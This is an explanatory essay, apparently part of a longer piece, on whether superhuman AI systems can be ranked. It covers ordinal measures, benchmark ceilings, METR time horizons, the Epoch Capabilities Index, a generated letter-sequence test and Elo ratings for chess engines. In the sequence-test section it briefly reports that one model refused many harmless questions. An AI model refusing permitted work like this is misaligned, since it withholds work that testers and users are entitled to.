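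In a simpler version, the evaders are machines with at most *m* internal states, so only finitely many of them behave differently. A predictor with enough memory can win by listing them all, playing whatever the first machine on the list would play, and crossing off every machine whose moves don't match what it sees. Because the list is finite, the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. An evader with more states can in turn simulate predictors and play the opposite. Every level therefore has a predictor that can beat it, but no finite predictor can beat every level. If two predictors reach the same level, the one that stops making mistakes sooner ranks higher.

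That gives a total order with no ceiling, which is what we want for superintelligent systems. But it mostly ranks systems by computing resources, because a big enough opponent can always win. Hibbard accepts this and considers the quantity of resources an important part of intelligence. The levels are also all or nothing. A predictor that beats every evader up to level 50 except one weak one at level 1 scores 0, and ranks below a predictor that can beat only level 1.

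In the version based on computing time, Alexander and Hibbard's *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) rates a predictor by how quickly the running times of the evaders it beats can grow as the game goes on. The paper separates this idea from the particular numbered list of growth rates used to assign levels, a choice Alexander and Hibbard call somewhat arbitrary. On a list that runs *n*, *n*<sup>2</sup>, *n*<sup>3</sup> and so on, a predictor that beats evaders with running times up to *n*<sup>5</sup> is at level 5. On a list that runs *n*, *n*<sup>5</sup>, *n*<sup>10</sup>, it is at level 2. One alternative they offer is to use computer scientists' existing classes, which ignore constant factors, so that 3*n*<sup>2</sup> and 100*n*<sup>2</sup> belong together. A predictor then falls into many overlapping classes and gets no single score.

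They also proved that no computer program can determine, for every pair of predictors, which has the higher score on Hibbard's measure. Take a weak predictor that always plays 1 and a strong one that ranks above it. For any computer program, we can build a third predictor that always plays 1 while the program is running and copies the strong predictor once the program has stopped. The third predictor ranks above the weak one only if the program eventually stops. So if a method could compare every pair of predictors, we could use it to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do that. We may still be able to compare a particular pair.

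### Why use ordinals?

Alexander and Hibbard argue that real numbers are a poor fit for growth rates. Suppose we could score every growth rate with a real number, so that faster growth always scored higher and scores had no upper limit. We could then pick a function *f*<sub>1</sub> that scores more than 1, *f*<sub>2</sub> that scores more than 2, and so on. Define *g*(*n*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*n*) + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*n*). This function eventually exceeds each function on the list, so its score would have to be higher than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

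Ordinals leave room for *g* because they continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal above every whole number is *ω*, followed by *ω* + 1, *ω* + 2 and eventually *ω*·2, *ω*<sup>2</sup> and larger ordinals. On one of the scales that Alexander and Hibbard describe, *ω* stands for running times that grow like *n*, *ω*·2 for 2*n* and *ω*<sup>2</sup> for *n*<sup>2</sup>. This scale makes fine distinctions but gives every sufficiently strong predictor the same score, infinity. A second scale, based on functions that grow much faster, gives ordinal scores to stronger predictors but separates them less finely. To compare two superintelligent predictors, we would have to choose a scale that gives both ordinal scores and still distinguishes between them.

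The case against real numbers is weaker if we only want to rank systems. The proof covers all functions, including those no computer could calculate, but AI systems are programs, and all possible programs can be put in one numbered list. Georg Cantor showed that fractions can reproduce any ranking of the items in such a list. We might have to fit infinitely many systems between 0 and 1, and then the gaps between their scores would mean nothing. So we need ordinals only if a step up the scale must have a minimum size, and even that requirement makes little difference when we compare two actual systems.

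### What one agent knows about another

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, uses ordinals to measure what an agent knows. Each of his agents lists everything it knows, forever, without observing anything or taking any other action. It knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. He calls an agent mechanical if a computer program could produce its list.

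He scores the agents by how far they can count with programs that represent ordinals. A program that prints nothing represents 0. A program that prints that program represents 1, a program that prints the program for 1 represents 2, and so on. Somebody who sees the pattern can write a program that prints all of these forever, and this represents *ω*. A program that prints that one represents *ω* + 1. In general, a program that prints only valid programs is valid, and represents the first ordinal above all those represented by the programs it prints. An agent's level is the first ordinal above all those represented by programs it knows to be valid. If it recognises only the programs for the whole numbers, its level is *ω*. If it also recognises the program for *ω*, its level is at least *ω* + 1.

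Inventing larger ordinals keeps requiring new ideas, because each pattern for generating them eventually runs out. Alexander conjectures but has not proved that each new idea takes strictly more intelligence than the ones before. An agent could also be good at inventing ordinals and poor at everything else.

His more surprising main theorem is that A has the higher level if it knows B's code and knows that B is truthful. Since A knows the code, it can write a program that prints every program B knows to be valid. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that all of those programs are valid. If A also knows that any program printing only valid programs is itself valid, it knows that its own program is valid. That program represents an ordinal above every ordinal B knows.

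It follows that two agents can't both know these things about each other, or each would rank above the other. A machine also seems unable to design a more intelligent machine if it knows its creation's code and truthfulness, which contradicts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Alexander concludes only that an explosion isn't inevitable. The theorem wouldn't apply, for example, if two designers each wrote half the code and kept it secret from the other, because neither would know enough.

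The theorem is correct for these agents, but I. J. Good's machines would work to deadlines. Alexander's agents have unlimited time, so a machine would score no higher on his measure for finding in a second what its designer would find in a thousand years. Truthfulness is also a demanding requirement, because a company can have every line of a system's code and still be unable to prove that the system never asserts a false mathematical statement.

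Alexander concedes that "true intelligence probably is not a total ordering" and defends his measure by comparing it to IQ, which also gives each person one number. Even in his system, a higher-level agent needn't know everything that a lower-level agent knows.

### Applying the measures to two real systems

Nobody could use Alexander's measure, as it stands, to compare two real systems. He imagines ordering each system to state only facts it knows and then cutting off all its inputs, but he admits that a system might say nothing or deliberately state a falsehood such as 1 = 0. A single false claim about ordinals would leave a system without a valid score. His theorem could rank two systems only if one could prove from the other's code that the other is truthful.

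Hibbard's game would be easy to play, and he mentions a website that ran tournaments of it with limits on computing resources. Finding a system's exact level would be much harder, because there are about 10<sup>26</sup> ways to wire up an evader with ten internal states. Many of these evaders behave identically, but there are still too many to test a system against them all. A tournament could use a sample, but beating the sample doesn't show that a system would beat every evader at that level.

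Optimization power suits closed problems such as choosing a van's route or laying out a computer chip. To compare two systems, we would have to give them the same goal, tools and number of tries, agree on the list of possible outcomes, and then find out how rare their results are. If we do this by generating outcomes at random, a 10-bit result turns up about once in a thousand samples but a 40-bit result only about once in a trillion, so the gap between two systems is harder to measure the better they are.

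Learning efficiency and spending are easier to measure. We could give both systems tasks that neither has seen, count the examples each needs to reach a fixed score, and repeat the test at several budgets. We would first have to choose the tasks, score and budgets, and decide whether the price includes training. Matching what the systems already know would be much harder, because their developers have trained them on different data. Without matching their knowledge, we could still find out which system does better on new tasks for the money, but not which is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

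## What do current AI scores show once systems pass human performance?

Buyers and journalists already compare AI systems by published test scores, which can usually separate a weak system from a strong one. To rank two systems that both surpass people, a scale also needs numbers above the human range and a way to define what they mean.

### Scales defined by people

IQ has no such numbers, because an IQ score is a rank within a population. Test designers find what share of people a candidate outperforms, then convert that share to a score using a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outperforms about 84 per cent of people is one standard deviation above the average and scores 115. The best of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, with an IQ of about 195.

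Like DeepMind's Superhuman level, the IQ scale can't separate two machines that both outperform everybody. The bell curve would give a score of 200 to one person in about 76 billion, but no population that large exists. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of chapter 6 of Bostrom's book, Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and points out that we would have little idea what it could do. It might only have special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions. The bell curve would give that score to one person in a population whose size is a number with nearly 39,000 digits.

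Ranking machines against other machines instead would lower an unchanged system's score whenever better systems came out. The human population is not entirely stable either. Hernández-Orallo (2017) argues in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* that "human-level" intelligence is becoming a more troublesome idea as technology enhances some people's abilities and weakens others'.

### Rating the questions

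In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the questions instead of ranking the AI systems. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), has 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has a written guide that describes its levels, from 0 to 5+, with examples. The language model GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

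A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To find it, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, calculate the share the system gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If testers repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, that percentage would fall below 40, but the share correct at each level wouldn't change, so the ability would still be 4.3. Testing more systems wouldn't change it either, which is an advantage over IQ.

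The levels still refer to people. A question is at level *l* if 10<sup>*l*</sup> people is the smallest sample with a 95 per cent chance of including someone who answers it correctly. Level 3 takes 1,000 people and level 5 takes 100,000. Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb, starting from how many people reach each stage of education, and didn't test such samples.

By the same rule, level 9 takes a billion people and level 10 takes ten billion, which is more than are alive. Although the scales are supposed to have no upper limit, the rule can't be used to assign a level to a question nobody alive can answer. Somebody could write guides for higher levels, but would need another reason for putting one such question at level 12 and another at level 15.

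The top level in the existing guides, 5+, covers everything from level 5 upwards, including what *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as demands beyond the guide's highest example. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab analysed ADeLe results for 21 models and found that at least one model had passed level 5 in every area. Because the questions stop at level 5, any ability score above 5 is extrapolated from how reliably a system answers questions that are easy for it.

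Suppose system A misses 4 of 200 questions at level 5 and system B misses 2. If each extra level of difficulty cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a seventh, A's ability is 6.9 and B's is 7.3. B's whole lead comes from two questions, and mistakes in the official answers could easily explain it.

The human end of the scale is uncertain too. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each level to the success rate of the whole world population. The Policy Lab considers extrapolating to the whole world too fragile for now, and used only the paper's data on 13- and 14-year-old students. In every comparison it could make, models overtook good students of that age in 2023 or 2024. These results help in judging how far AI has come, but not in ranking two systems far above level 5.

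### Ceilings

A test with a fixed list of questions has a ceiling, which is the highest score it can give. Two systems that reach the ceiling get the same score, even if one could have answered much harder questions.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Astra's score left room for only about one more problem, worth about 2.3 points, so even a vastly better mathematician could score only slightly higher.

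Errors in a test matter more when scores are near the maximum. Epoch's update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether systems can fix faults in real software. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, about 28 per cent of the set, and found that at least 59 per cent of those problems had checks that reject correct solutions. A flawless programmer could therefore lose marks on about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If one system scores 88 per cent and another 86, the second may just have written more correct solutions that the checks rejected.

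ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows a different problem, which is that one system can have two very different scores. The test replaces Chollet's grid puzzles with interactive environments that resemble small video games, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

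Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent on a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. That seems right for comparing models, but a customer would probably use the model with whatever software works best. A rival that scored 80 per cent on the Standard harness and 90 per cent with its own company's features would be ahead of Astra in the first comparison and behind in the second.

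People can solve every environment, so a system that solves them all has only matched people on the number solved. Two superintelligent systems should both solve them all, so that number would not separate them. The number of actions they need could, but only if the score keeps rising after a system does better than people. Suppose people finish a game in 200 actions, system A in 100 and system B in 50. If a test gives full marks for 200 actions or fewer, A and B tie, although B is twice as efficient.

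When systems score near the maximum on a test, the usual response is to write a harder one. This works as long as somebody can write the questions and check the answers, which becomes difficult when the systems can answer questions that the examiners can't.

### How long a task can a system complete?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no fixed maximum, called the time horizon. METR finds out how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

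METR's January 2026 table lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust.

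The measurements become unreliable because there are too few long tasks to show where a strong system starts to fail. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people 16 hours, there are 20 of them, and system A completes 18 while system B completes 19. To estimate their time horizons, we have to extend their success curves past 16 hours. If each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 2.7, A's time horizon is 73 hours and B's is 123, so one extra task adds 50 hours. If each doubling divides the odds by only about 1.8, the same results give about 200 hours and 480. B leads in both cases, but only because of one task, and the size of its lead depends mostly on the assumed curve.

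The required success rate matters as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's table from the previous month gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of more than five hours, but that measure requires only a 50 per cent success rate. The ranking of two systems can also change when the required rate rises from 50 to 99 per cent, if one attempts longer tasks and the other makes fewer careless mistakes.

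METR could add longer tasks, but somebody would have to spend weeks or months on each one to time it. Tasks that no person can do have no human completion time, so the scale can't cover them. Experts could guess how long such a task would take a large team, but the ranking of two superintelligent systems would then depend on guesses about work that nobody has done.

Long tasks aren't always hard. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise of ten simple additions, which is harder to get completely right than one addition but needs no more mathematical skill. Checking a million invoices would take a person years, and so might finding a new proof. A system that can check the invoices but can't find the proof has a long time horizon on paperwork.

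### One number from many tests

Another way to deal with ceilings is to join tests of different difficulty into one scale. When the best systems all get full marks on an easy test, a harder one can still separate them, and systems that have taken both tests show how much harder it is. The Epoch Capabilities Index works like this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it, which resembles the item response theory that psychologists use to mark exams. Each system has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the predicted score is

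score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A system whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose system A has taken only test X, which has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, and scored 88 per cent. The formula gives this score when *C* is about 2. System B has taken only test Y, which has a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, and scored 27 per cent, so its *C* is about 2.5. B is therefore ahead by about half a unit, although it scored much lower and the two systems took different tests.

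Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model's *C* is called a latent ability score because it is inferred from test results.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully capture what a system can do. They chose it for simplicity and found that it predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do better than predicted on GeoBench. A general factor has the same limit, which matters most when two systems have nearly the same *C*.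 The ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

### Where is the human level?

Nothing in the formula refers to people. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between *C* and *D* matters. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also leave the scores unchanged. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts that they score about 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande.

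The published index uses two models as its fixed points. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities. Like the Celsius scale, the index has no true zero. People could be placed on it if they took the same benchmarks, but the scale would continue past their scores. That makes the index more promising than IQ for ranking superhuman systems.

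In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. That gap is 85 per cent of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch estimates progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so 17 points is a little more than a year's progress.

We can use the difference to predict a test result. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 20 per cent on a benchmark that fits the formula, and GPT-5 scores 50 per cent. Those scores are odds of success of 1:4 and 1:1, so 20 points on the scale multiply the odds by 4. Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 should then multiply them by 4<sup>0.85</sup>, or about 3.2, giving Astra a score of about 76 per cent.

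The scores are not based on a human population, although they look like IQs. The percentage difference between two scores also doesn't measure how much more capable one model is, because it depends on the values chosen for the fixed points. Astra's 167 is 11 per cent more than GPT-5's 150, but with the fixed points at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, Astra would score 67, which is 34 per cent more than GPT-5's 50. The index doesn't show whether either model surpasses people, or that Astra is better than GPT-5 at everything.

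Even the claim that two gaps are equal depends on the formula. Suppose three systems have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Raising *e* to the power of each capability and difficulty changes the capabilities to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and a formula adjusted to match predicts exactly the same scores. The gaps are now unequal, and no test result could show which version is right. So Ho and colleagues' finding that the best systems improved by a steady 0.55 units a year can't alone show that progress in intelligence is linear. They also found that each extra unit goes with a time horizon about 40 times as long, so the same steady progress looks exponential when measured in hours.

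*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that scores on Epoch's index also change when Epoch adds models or benchmarks. The changes can be small. For example, Epoch has listed OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. *Frontier Lag* adds that the index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may think. A system that reaches a score at great expense therefore gets as much credit as one that reaches it cheaply.

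Other organisations combine different tests from those in Epoch's index. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September 2026, scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Astra scored 53 in the table of 7 September. Converting that five-point difference into points on Epoch's index would require comparing the scores of many systems on both indexes.

### A system that gets everything right

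Combining tests raises the ceiling only to the level of the hardest one. In the formula, a score of 100 per cent requires an infinite capability, *C*. If a system gets full marks on every benchmark, a *C* of 10 fits its results better than 5, and 20 fits better still, so the test results alone give no finite estimate.

The program that Ho and colleagues used does give a finite value of *C*, because it adds a penalty for large numbers. Suppose a system gets full marks on ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. The *C* that minimises the sum of the squared errors plus 0.1 × *C*<sup>2</sup> is about 2.95. If we reduce the penalty to 0.01 × *C*<sup>2</sup>, it rises to about 3.55. The difference is more than a year of progress at 0.55 units a year, and it comes entirely from the analyst's choice of penalty.

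A second system with full marks on the same benchmarks would get the same estimate. If it had full marks on a longer list of benchmarks, it would usually get a higher estimate, even if the first system could have passed the extra tests just as easily.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar model to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, but it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average capability of models that first went on sale in the same month. That is sensible for a price index. However, if two superintelligent systems came out in the same month and the tests couldn't measure either of them well, their estimates would be close together however different the systems were.

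Harder benchmarks would solve this for a while. Their difficulty is hard to estimate at first because nearly every system does badly on them, and Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates improve once the leading systems start passing the benchmarks, but by then those systems are also getting closer to the maximum score again.

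### Setting questions that nobody can answer yet

Rating a question's difficulty before any person or system has solved it requires examining the question itself. Hernández-Orallo (2026) does this in *Artificiality's First Exam* with a new version of his letter-sequence test, the C-test. An examiner can easily generate a sequence from a rule, but a candidate who sees only the sequence may find the rule very hard to recover.

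In the new test, a language model writes a rule in plain English, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element", which gives H, H, L, B, B, C and so on. The model follows each rule several times, and Hernández-Orallo keeps only the rules that give consistent results. He then checks that no rival rule that is about as simple fits the terms shown but continues differently. For example, *a*, *b*, *b*, *c*, *c* is a bad question because the next letter is *c* if the rule is to write the *n*th letter *n* times, but *d* if it is to write *a* once and every other letter twice. Showing more terms eventually rules out the rivals.

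The last step measures the difficulty. A small language model, which serves as the reference machine, sees the start of the sequence and a hint, and has to produce the terms that follow. The difficulty in bits is

−log<sub>2</sub>(probability of the hint) + log<sub>2</sub>(number of tokens used),

for the hint that makes this total smallest. The probability is the one that the reference model gives to the hint after seeing the sequence, and tokens are the pieces of text that it reads and writes. If a hint has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the model then needs 4,096 tokens, the difficulty is 10 + 12 = 22 bits. Each extra bit doubles the time that a systematic search for the answer would take, so this scale gives a gap between two systems a definite meaning. The hint is also what lets a weak model set questions for a strong one, because following a good hint is much easier than thinking of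 it.

Hernández-Orallo generated 151 questions, and 51 passed all the checks with the model Qwen3-14B as the reference. He gave them to 12 language models, each of which had to produce the next five terms correctly. Harder questions had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability on this test is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten models that are also on Epoch's index, the two measures correlated at 0.76.

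The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell to a success rate of one in three at about 190 bits, and the hardest question was at 380. The test could therefore still measure stronger systems, although it had only a few questions in that range. A system that could solve questions at 300 bits, for example, would clearly rank above GPT-5.6 Sol on this test.

But the choice of reference machine matters here, as it does for the Legg-Hutter score. It made little difference to a comparison between strong and weak models, but it changed the order of two that were close. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Gemini 3.8 Flash is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, falling to a success rate of one in three at 171 bits, compared with 165 for Fable. With another small model, Phi-4, Fable is ahead, at 174 bits to Gemini's 162. The two reference models also approved different sets of questions, and with so few questions the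 reversal could be chance. Fable also refused many questions, so Hernández-Orallo tested a version that could fall back on another model.

The difficulty estimates are also upper limits. If the search misses a simple hint, a question may be rated at 300 bits when a clever candidate could solve it with 100. This is most likely to be a problem with superintelligent systems, because they may notice patterns that neither the examiner nor the small model would.

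All the questions are sequences, mostly based on English-language and Western knowledge, so the test covers a narrow part of what people mean by intelligence. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to games and other interactive problems. The reference model can still approve only questions whose winning hint it can follow. A smaller reference model, Qwen3-8B, approved only 32 questions, the hardest at 190 bits.

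## Can two superhuman systems be ranked by playing against each other?

In a contest, nobody has to write questions that are hard enough, because each system's opponent supplies the difficulty, which rises as both systems improve. The rules decide who wins, so people can tell which system won even if both play far better than they do. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI put the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero in the same top class, but AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of the 100 games they played from the normal starting position in 2017.

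### Turning results into ratings

Chess players and many others turn such results into Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised them. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A has a rating of *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has a rating of *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

When A leads by 200 points, the power of ten is 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.32, so A's expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. The expected score is 0.91 with a lead of 400 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. We can also calculate a lead from a result. AlphaZero averaged 0.64 a game against Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points.

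After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where the organisers choose *K*. Suppose *K* is 10 and A leads B by 200 points, which gives A an expected score of 0.76. A gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If A does average 0.76 against B, its gains and losses cancel out in the long run. If A averages more, its lead grows until the expected score matches the results.

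The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. Like that index, Elo ratings have no true zero, but the gap between two ratings predicts a score. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should score 0.91 against C, which we can test by having them play.

### Ranking chess engines

Chess programs, or engines, have been too strong for the best humans for about twenty years, and hobbyists routinely rank them. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives ratings for several variants of chess from a volunteer group, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). Two of the variants are Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and Chess324, which uses a different set of shuffled positions. Here are the ratings, with margins of error, of five engines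 that appear on both lists.

| Engine | Fischer random | Chess324 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 ± 8 | 3822 ± 5 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 ± 9 | 3829 ± 5 |
| PlentyChess 8.0.0 | 4076 ± 12 | 3809 ± 5 |
| Viridithas 20.0.0 | 4068 ± 11 | 3792 ± 5 |
| Berserk 14 | 4040 ± 9 | 3764 ± 5 |

The lists clearly separate Stockfish from Berserk, by 53 points on one and 65 on the other, but they don't show whether Stockfish or Reckless is better. Reckless is 8 points ahead in Fischer random, which predicts a score of only 51 per cent, and Stockfish is 7 points ahead in Chess324. The margins of error overlap in both cases. The gaps are large further down the lists. In Fischer random, Reckless is 433 points ahead of the engine in 55th place and should score 92 per cent against it.

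All five engines are rated 264 to 279 points higher on the first list than on the second. Each list has its own pool of opponents, and somebody has to set the general level of the ratings in each pool, just as Epoch had to fix its index at two models. The difference therefore doesn't show that the same version of Stockfish is 264 points better at one variant than at the other. Rating gaps within a list show relative strength, but ratings from different lists can't be compared.

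Chess ratings also can't be compared directly between engines and people. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, is 2882, the highest any human has reached in classical chess. Stockfish is rated about 3650 on CCRL's main list for standard chess. From that 768-point gap, the Elo formula predicts that Stockfish would score about 99 per cent against Carlsen. The prediction may not be far wrong, but subtracting the ratings is not valid, because Carlsen earned his against people and Stockfish earned its rating against engines.

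Human and engine ratings can be linked only through games between people and engines, and this no longer works for the strongest engines. According to the Stockfish FAQ, placing the program on a human rating scale has become almost impossible, because a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. If the human loses every game, the results can't show whether the gap is 1,000 rating points or 3,000.

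Hobbyists have tried to convert CCRL ratings to FIDE ratings anyway. One table on the forum TalkChess converts 3400 to 2926. A poster in the thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* prefers to multiply the CCRL rating by 0.70 and add 840, which gives 3220. The two results differ by almost 300 points, and the poster warns that extrapolating beyond the range of the data is useless.

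Even two lists of engines can differ in how far apart they place strong and weak players. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, compares CCRL's main list with that of a similar group, CEGT. The two lists agree at around 3500, but CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher for engines about as strong as good human amateurs. He attributes this to the different programs the groups use to calculate ratings. An engine rated 3500 on both lists might therefore lead a much weaker engine by 1,300 points on CEGT's list and 1,100 on CCRL's. Small gaps are calculated from many games between the two engines or their close rivals, while a large one has to be added up along a chain of intermediate opponents.

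### How many games does it take?

In chess, White moves first and has an advantage. In 30,000 games between engines reported in the forum thread *Diary STC rating list*, White won 8,976 and Black won 1,908. A fair match therefore gives each player White equally often. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) includes this requirement in its definition of outperforming. Two players play games in pairs, swapping roles within each pair, and one outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher no matter how many pairs they play.

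Ismail suggests that 20 repetitions may be enough to show whether a human or an AI is better at chess, but that backgammon would take more, presumably because of the dice. Ranking two engines of nearly equal strength takes far more games, and Stockfish's developers typically use tens of thousands. An engine that leads another by 2 Elo points should score 50.3 per cent against it. If 64 per cent of their games are drawn, it takes about 43,000 games for that lead to be twice its standard error.

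Engines can play that many games because a game can take seconds and costs little. A contest between two superintelligent systems to design a drug or run a company could take months, and we might see it only once.

### Draws and perfect play

The 30,000-game test ended in a draw 64 per cent of the time. Stockfish's developers say the proportion of draws approaches 100 per cent when engines of similar strength start from a balanced position and have plenty of time. In their example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, the winner took more than 90 per cent of the decisive games but scored only 58.5 per cent overall, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Ignoring the draws would raise the lead to about 390 points.

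Testers reduce draws by starting games from positions that clearly favour one side, and this widens the Elo gap between engines. If only 40 of the 100 games had been draws and the other 60 had split in the same proportion, the same engines would have been about 184 points apart. The size of an Elo lead therefore depends partly on the starting positions. For example, when AlphaZero and Stockfish played another 1,200 games from twelve popular openings, AlphaZero scored 61 per cent, and its lead fell from 100 points to 78.

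Perfect play would set a limit on the ratings. Ismail notes that researchers proved in 2007 that two perfect checkers players would draw every game. Nobody has solved chess, but suppose that it is also a draw, and that an engine plays 100 games against a perfect player, drawing 99 and losing one. The perfect player scores 50.5 per cent and leads by less than 4 rating points. Giving it more computing power could not extend its lead over that engine.

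A perfect player also might not finish first in a tournament. It never loses, but it may not be good at setting traps for opponents who make mistakes. In 2017, Stockfish didn't lose a game in a season of the Top Chess Engine Championship but failed to reach the final because it didn't beat enough of the weaker engines. So two perfect players would tie with each other but could have different ratings, depending on how many points each takes from other opponents.

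Two superintelligent systems would presumably both play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no number of games would show which was more capable. Contests can separate them only in games too hard for at least one of them to play perfectly. The same limit applies to any task with a best possible answer.

### A superhuman claim with its evidence

Researchers often call a game-playing program superhuman without stating how much better than people it is. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) are more careful in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In the online game Generals.io, two players move armies around a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. Their agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, entirely by playing against itself. It then played people and other programs on the game's public ladder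 for two months.

It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 per cent. Against the strongest group, people rated 100 or more, it won 110 of 158 games, or about 70 per cent. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best of all time by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18. Those results correspond to Elo leads of about 180 and 100 points. The two humans share the highest rating any person reached during the period, so we would expect the leads to be similar. The second match had only 50 games, so the difference could easily be chance.

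The agent also came first in all ten weekly standings, but this is less convincing than it sounds, because the website displays a cautious rating that rises as a player completes more games, and the ten tables mostly reflect the same long run of results. Straka and colleagues therefore collected all 173,776 ranked games from the two months and recalculated every player's rating from the same starting point. The agent came first under every method they used, but confidence in the result varied. These are the figures for Elo.

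| Value of *K* | Agent's lead | Chance that another player is rated at least as high | Same, among players with 100 games or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

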